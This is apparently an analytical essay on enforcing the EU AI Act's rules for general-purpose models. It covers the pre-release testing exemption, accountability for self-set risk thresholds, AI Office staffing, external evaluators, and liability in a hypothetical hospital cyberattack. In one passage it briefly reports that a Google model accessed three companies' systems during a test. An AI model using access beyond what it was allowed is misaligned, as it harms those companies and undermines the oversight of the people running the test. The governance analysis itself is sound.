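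On this reading, an unreleased model in a test isn't yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, so its provider has no duty under Article 55 to mitigate its risks. The possibility of a fine strengthens this argument, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties. The exemption also has a practical justification, since companies have to test dangerous capabilities somewhere, and they might test less thoroughly or disclose less about what went wrong if every failed test could lead to a fine.

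People familiar with the matter took the opposing view, telling Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Act gives this view some support. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen during training. That duty would make little sense if the rules on general-purpose models never applied before release.

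The Code's recitals also describe risk management as covering development before a model reaches the market, citing two recitals of the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this when they signed the Code. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override a definition in the Act. Article 52 shows that a duty to notify can begin early, but it doesn't show that the duty to mitigate does too.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models the companies were testing. It covers research before a model goes on the market, so it would be little help to a company that was testing a model it already sold. It is less clear whether it would cover an unreleased version of such a model.

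The Commission may be able to pursue the companies without winning this argument. Both sell models that the Act clearly covers, and the incidents may reveal weaknesses in how they assess those models too. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can be a reason to update a Model Report. The Commission could therefore ask what the incidents mean for the models already on sale, and that alone would probably justify its information requests. The exemption is a much better defence against a fine based only on what happened in the tests than against those requests.

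OpenAI's conduct may slightly weaken its position. Euractiv links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, which would be odd if the company were certain the Act didn't apply. But a company can notify as a precaution, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the EU considers its existing rules sufficient, while legal experts question how far they extend. The answer will also matter to other companies, such as Google, which disclosed in September that one of its models had accessed three companies' systems during a test.

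The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Opening them would be the first formal step towards a possible fine, not a finding that either company broke the law.

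A decision could take much longer. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. Under that act, the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

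## Whether the arrangement secures accountability or blurs responsibility

A company that sets its own risk threshold can still be accountable for it, as long as someone else can question the threshold and act on the answer. Critics object that so many parties influence each threshold that none of them is properly accountable for it.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under the Code, the provider is the actor and the main forum is the Commission, working through the AI Office.

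The critics' worry is known as the "problem of many hands". Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility and proposed judging each official by what that person caused and chose.

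Thompson was writing about governments, but thresholds under the Code have a similar history. Parliament and the Council left the level of acceptable risk out of the Act, and the chairs left it out of the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board then found adequate. The provider chooses the level, an outside evaluator may test the model, and the AI Office receives the framework but doesn't have to respond.

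### How the arrangement compares with Bovens's definition

| What accountability requires | What the Act and the Code provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The actor explains and justifies its conduct | The framework and the Model Report | The provider can express its risk estimate in a single word |
| The forum can ask questions | Requests for information, interviews with staff, evaluations of the model | The AI Office doesn't have to ask |
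| The forum can pass judgement | The Commission can find that a provider broke Article 55 | Nobody has defined "acceptable" |
| The actor may face consequences | Required safeguards, withdrawal from the market, fines | There is no public case yet |

The power to interview staff, reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), could help with the problem of many hands. Investigators could ask individual employees who chose a threshold and who objected to it.

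All four parts exist on paper, which is more than many countries have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a duty to identify systemic risks in advance as the first link in the chain of accountability. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have some provision on risk assessment. Many of these provisions don't make assessment compulsory, but those in the EU and South Korea do.

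*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that accountability mostly takes place after the event. This is a serious drawback when the event could be a mass-casualty attack. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that companies take more care if they expect someone to judge them later.

A fine would provide only part of that incentive. If a hypothetical provider with a yearly turnover of €50 billion released a model that caused €10 billion of damage, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. Even if the fine were certain, it would equal only 15% of the damage. Lawsuits and bad publicity add to the deterrent, and the prospect of losing the EU market probably adds the most.

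### Do providers know best?

The case for the Code starts from providers' expertise. A provider has the model before anyone else, knows how it trained the model, and can test versions without safeguards, while the AI Office normally sees the results in a report. The argument is convincing as far as it concerns a model's capabilities.

But a good threshold also depends on facts outside the company. The danger from a model with a given level of hacking skill depends partly on how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves, which governments may know more about than providers do. The AI Office also has an unredacted copy of every signatory's framework, which no provider has, so it can see which thresholds are out of line with the rest.

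A company that knows its model well has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, and it also has money at stake. CSET warns that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for stock market listings, and Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish organisation Sitra argues that such high stakes encourage risk-taking (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

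A defender of the Code could accept all of this. The provider supplies its knowledge and proposes a threshold, and the Commission can step in if the result is too dangerous. The argument from expertise therefore depends on the Commission being willing and able to step in.

### Would fixed thresholds go out of date?

Fixed test scores would go out of date, which is a reason to make thresholds flexible, but the AI Office could also provide flexible thresholds through reference tiers.

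The Code makes companies revisit their thresholds. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. They check whether each framework suits the models they expect to have over the next year, and record any occasions when they didn't follow it and why.

That record of a company's own lapses would be very useful to a regulator. But the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so officials may have to ask for the assessment.

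### Does writing a threshold down make a company answerable?

Once a company has written down its threshold and the reasons for it, an official can compare both with what the company did, and the company can't easily invent a more convenient standard afterwards. This is the most important part of the case for the Code, because a regulator can then question what would otherwise be the company's private knowledge.

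The AI Office has questioned companies' criteria, at least in general terms. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office said at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that "marginal-risk" clauses are for exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a company take account of competitors' weaker safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The statement is a good sign, although it isn't clear whether any company changed its clause as a result.

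Officials can spot a contradiction or missing evidence in a framework without a standard of their own, but they need one to judge that a well-argued tier is too lenient. *Introduction* quotes Olsen, who includes "formulating and applying normative standards" in accountability. The Commission has the power to apply a standard for acceptable risk, but it hasn't publicly formulated one.

In law, the Commission judges the provider against Article 55, not against the provider's own tier, so following a lenient one is no defence. In practice, though, the provider's tier is the only specific standard available, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Critics' objection that the provider writes the standard for judging its own conduct will therefore keep much of its force until the Commission or a court explains what "acceptable" means.

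### A regulator with a stake in the Code

The Commission organised the drafting of the Code through the AI Office, endorsed the result and now uses it to enforce the Act. Together with the AI Board, it also monitors whether the Code achieves its objectives.

If thresholds under the Code turned out to be much too weak, the Commission would have to explain why it had found the Code adequate. That gives officials a reason to deal with weak thresholds quietly, or to avoid noticing them.

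The Commission can fairly reply that it never approved any provider's tiers, so it could reject a tier without contradicting itself. The EU courts, the European Parliament, the Ombudswoman and the Court of Auditors can also examine the Commission's work. The auditors criticised the disinformation code in 2021, but by then it had been running for about three years.

### Can each side blame the other?

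Article 55 of the Act places the duty on the provider, and adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. In a dispute over a lenient tier, the provider could argue that the Code let it choose the tier and that the AI Office had a copy, but the Commission could correctly answer that the legal duty was still the provider's.

The arrangement leaves unclear who is responsible for the level of risk. The legislature can truthfully say that it left the details to a code, the chairs that they left the level to providers, and a provider that it used a method the Commission had found adequate. The problem of many hands is therefore much worse for the choice of how much risk the public should bear than for the duty to comply.

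Even here, Thompson's test gives a reasonable answer, which is that the provider and the AI Office are each responsible for their own choices and neither is excused by what the other did. The provider picked the threshold and could have picked a stricter one, and the AI Office could have published guidance on acceptable risk.

### Does the AI Office have enough experts?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. Virkkunen told an MEP that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). McNeil writes that the Office was adding 38 people, but this matches the reported size of the existing safety team, so the 38 may be existing staff.

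In July 2025, the chairs supported a call for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. The safety unit has about 40 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, shared with the unit for regulation and compliance. Even if all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people.

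According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The best comparison is probably the 71 people who now work in the two units combined.

A rough calculation shows what the safety unit could do. Suppose three people spend 20 working days testing a model for each of the four specified risks. One model then takes 240 working days of staff time, slightly more than one person works in a year. A unit of 36 could test about 33 models a year if it did nothing else. (The Code suggests the 20 days, but the team of three is a guess.)

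The unit also has to read reports, follow up incidents and talk to providers, so it can probably test a handful of models thoroughly but can't repeat every company's tests. The Digital Omnibus added to the Office's work by making it responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

Judging thresholds takes far fewer people than testing models. Even with 15 providers, the most that the chairs assumed, a few specialists in each risk could read every framework and compare the tiers. A shortage of staff is therefore a poor explanation for having no public view on what level of risk is acceptable, although it is a good explanation for not testing every model.

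The AI Office may find it harder to get the right expertise than to add staff. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity among the safety unit's technical backgrounds, which helps in assessing cyber-offence risks but is less useful for judging a biological threshold. The chairs urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which has its own headhunters and pays technical staff much more than government usually does. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments in frontier AI, and proposed a foresight unit.

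The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. According to the European Commission, he works on the safety and verification of AI systems and will support model testing. With Abate and the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, the Office has access to more expertise than one would expect from its staff numbers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German MEP, still complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

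### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators could make up for some of what the AI Office lacks. The Code requires them to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, and free from its control when they reach conclusions. But the provider chooses the evaluator and controls its access to the model. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason not to upset the provider, even if it meets these requirements.

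In the Model Report, the provider must explain its choice of evaluator and include any available report the evaluator wrote, subject to confidentiality. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

The AI Office is also developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. If the Office gives less weight to evidence from low-scoring evaluators, providers will have a reason to avoid weak ones.

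There may not be enough good evaluators, however. Christoph says people qualified to assess the most advanced models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. A provider that proceeds without an evaluator because it found none suitable must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code gives outsiders better protection after release. Unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the provider picks the evaluators, using criteria that it writes itself and that must be reasonable.

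Even an excellent evaluator doesn't solve the problem of lenient thresholds, because an evaluator's job under the Code is to test models, not to judge where a tier should start. The invented Provider B, whose hacking tier starts at a score of 80%, could have such an evaluator confirm that its model scores 61%, and it would still release the model without extra safeguards.

### What the public can see

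Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. CSET criticises these limits because they reduce public scrutiny.

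There are good reasons to keep some material confidential. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could help attackers, and companies might write less frankly if they had to publish everything. These reasons are much weaker for the thresholds, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already publish in some form.

The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to publish its opinion of a framework, so an outsider can't tell whether officials accepted a threshold after examining it or never looked at it. The public therefore has trouble judging both the company and the regulator that is supposed to hold it to account.

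### Who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 addresses the problem of many hands inside a company by requiring each signatory to define four responsibilities and assign them to suitable people. The last column shows an allocation that the Code presumes to be sufficient if it is appropriate for the company's risks.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
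| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking risk management, including doing risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

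Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, but all signatories must give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. One of the Code's suggested signs of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

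Keeping risk assessment separate from product development is sensible, because someone who needs a release to succeed is badly placed to judge whether it is safe. But Commitment 8 doesn't specify who chooses the risk tiers or who signs off on a model's release. The Code treats a framework as "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require.

A company could therefore fill all four roles and still be unclear about who chose its 80% tier. The Model Report has to describe how the company decided to go ahead, but it doesn't have to name anyone. Providers already have to describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility, so they could easily fix this by adding the name or job title of the person who approves each tier and of anyone who can veto a release.

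The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 focuses on this allocation of roles as the area most in need of clarification. There don't seem to be companion reports on the other commitments yet. The closest is the AI Office's report on outside evaluators, published a week earlier.

Outsiders have begun to check for similar roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on criteria that include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. This grading can show whether a framework includes these roles, but not whether the risk officer could stop a release.

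### A model within its tiers causes serious harm

Suppose Provider B follows its framework throughout and releases its model in January 2027. The model scores 61%, and Provider B adds no extra safeguards because its tier starts at 80%. Criminals with little hacking experience then use the model to shut down hospitals in two EU countries, and patients die.

| | Under the AI Act | In civil law |
|---|---|---|
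| Provider B | Whether it properly assessed and mitigated the risk, and reported the incident | Compensation, if a court finds the model defective or the company negligent |
| Outside evaluator | No direct duty | Mainly its contract with Provider B, and possibly careless testing |
| Commission | How it used its supervisory powers | Compensation only in exceptional cases |

Under the Code, Provider B would have to report the incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, or within ten days if it involved a death. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, must include an analysis of the root cause.

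The deaths wouldn't prove that Provider B had broken the Act, because a company that accepts a small risk will sometimes be unlucky. Suppose that before the attack there was a 90% chance that Provider B had correctly estimated the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, and a 10% chance that the true risk was 1 in 20. If an attack happens in the first year, the chance that the estimate was correct falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.005), or about 15%. The attack would be strong evidence of a bad estimate, but the Commission would still have to examine what Provider B knew when it released the model.

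Provider B's safety margin allowed 18 percentage points for errors and improvements, so by its own reckoning the model's real score could rise to 79%. If published research had already shown that models scoring 65% let amateurs carry out serious attacks, Provider B would struggle to deny negligence. If nobody had good evidence of this, the Commission would have a much weaker case for a fine.

#### Compensation from the provider

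The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, and they would receive nothing from a fine, so they would have to sue in national courts. The criminals are the obvious defendants, but they may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would apply to the January release. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Injured patients and bereaved families could use it, but the hospitals couldn't, because only individuals can claim.

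A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would apply its own objective test, so Provider B's tier wouldn't decide this. The court could order the company to disclose evidence, and the framework and Model Report would be obvious documents to request. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant had shown to be likely.

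The victims would struggle most to show that a model is defective when it did what a criminal asked. A kitchen knife isn't defective because someone uses it as a weapon. The victims could reply that Provider B foresaw this kind of misuse, since its own framework covers it, and that people are entitled to expect safeguards against it. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept. Provider B might also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

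For a model already on sale in early December 2026, victims would have to use the older 1985 directive, which doesn't clearly cover software. They could also sue for negligence under national law, where they would usually have to prove fault. Following the Code would help Provider B argue that it took reasonable care, but a court wouldn't have to agree.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some of these negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Voss has complained that the EU is neglecting AI liability, and Uuk reports that other MEPs have proposed liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

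#### The evaluator and the Commission

The evaluator would probably bear little responsibility in this case, because it measured the model correctly and Provider B decided what the score meant. The Code's commitments bind the provider, so the evaluator's duties come mainly from its contract. If careless testing had produced a score that was much too low, victims might be able to sue the evaluator under national law.

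The scandal over French PIP breast implants provides a partial precedent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national law mainly determined whether patients could claim compensation from the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. EU law gave that body a formal role in protecting patients. Evaluators under the Code have no comparable role, so a claim against them would probably be harder.

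The Commission would have to explain why it had Provider B's framework for months without objecting. Victims could seek damages from the EU, but they would need to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and a direct link to their loss. The Act mostly lets the Commission choose when to intervene, which makes such a breach hard to prove. In 2004, the Court of Justice held that EU banking directives gave depositors no right to compensation for a national authority's poor supervision of a failed German bank.

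The Commission would therefore answer mainly to the European Parliament, which can question commissioners and, in an extreme case, force the whole Commission to resign. MEPs could ask whether anyone at the AI Office had examined the 80% tier and what they had concluded. The Code requires Provider B to keep a record of its key decisions, but it doesn't require the AI Office to record why it raised no objection.
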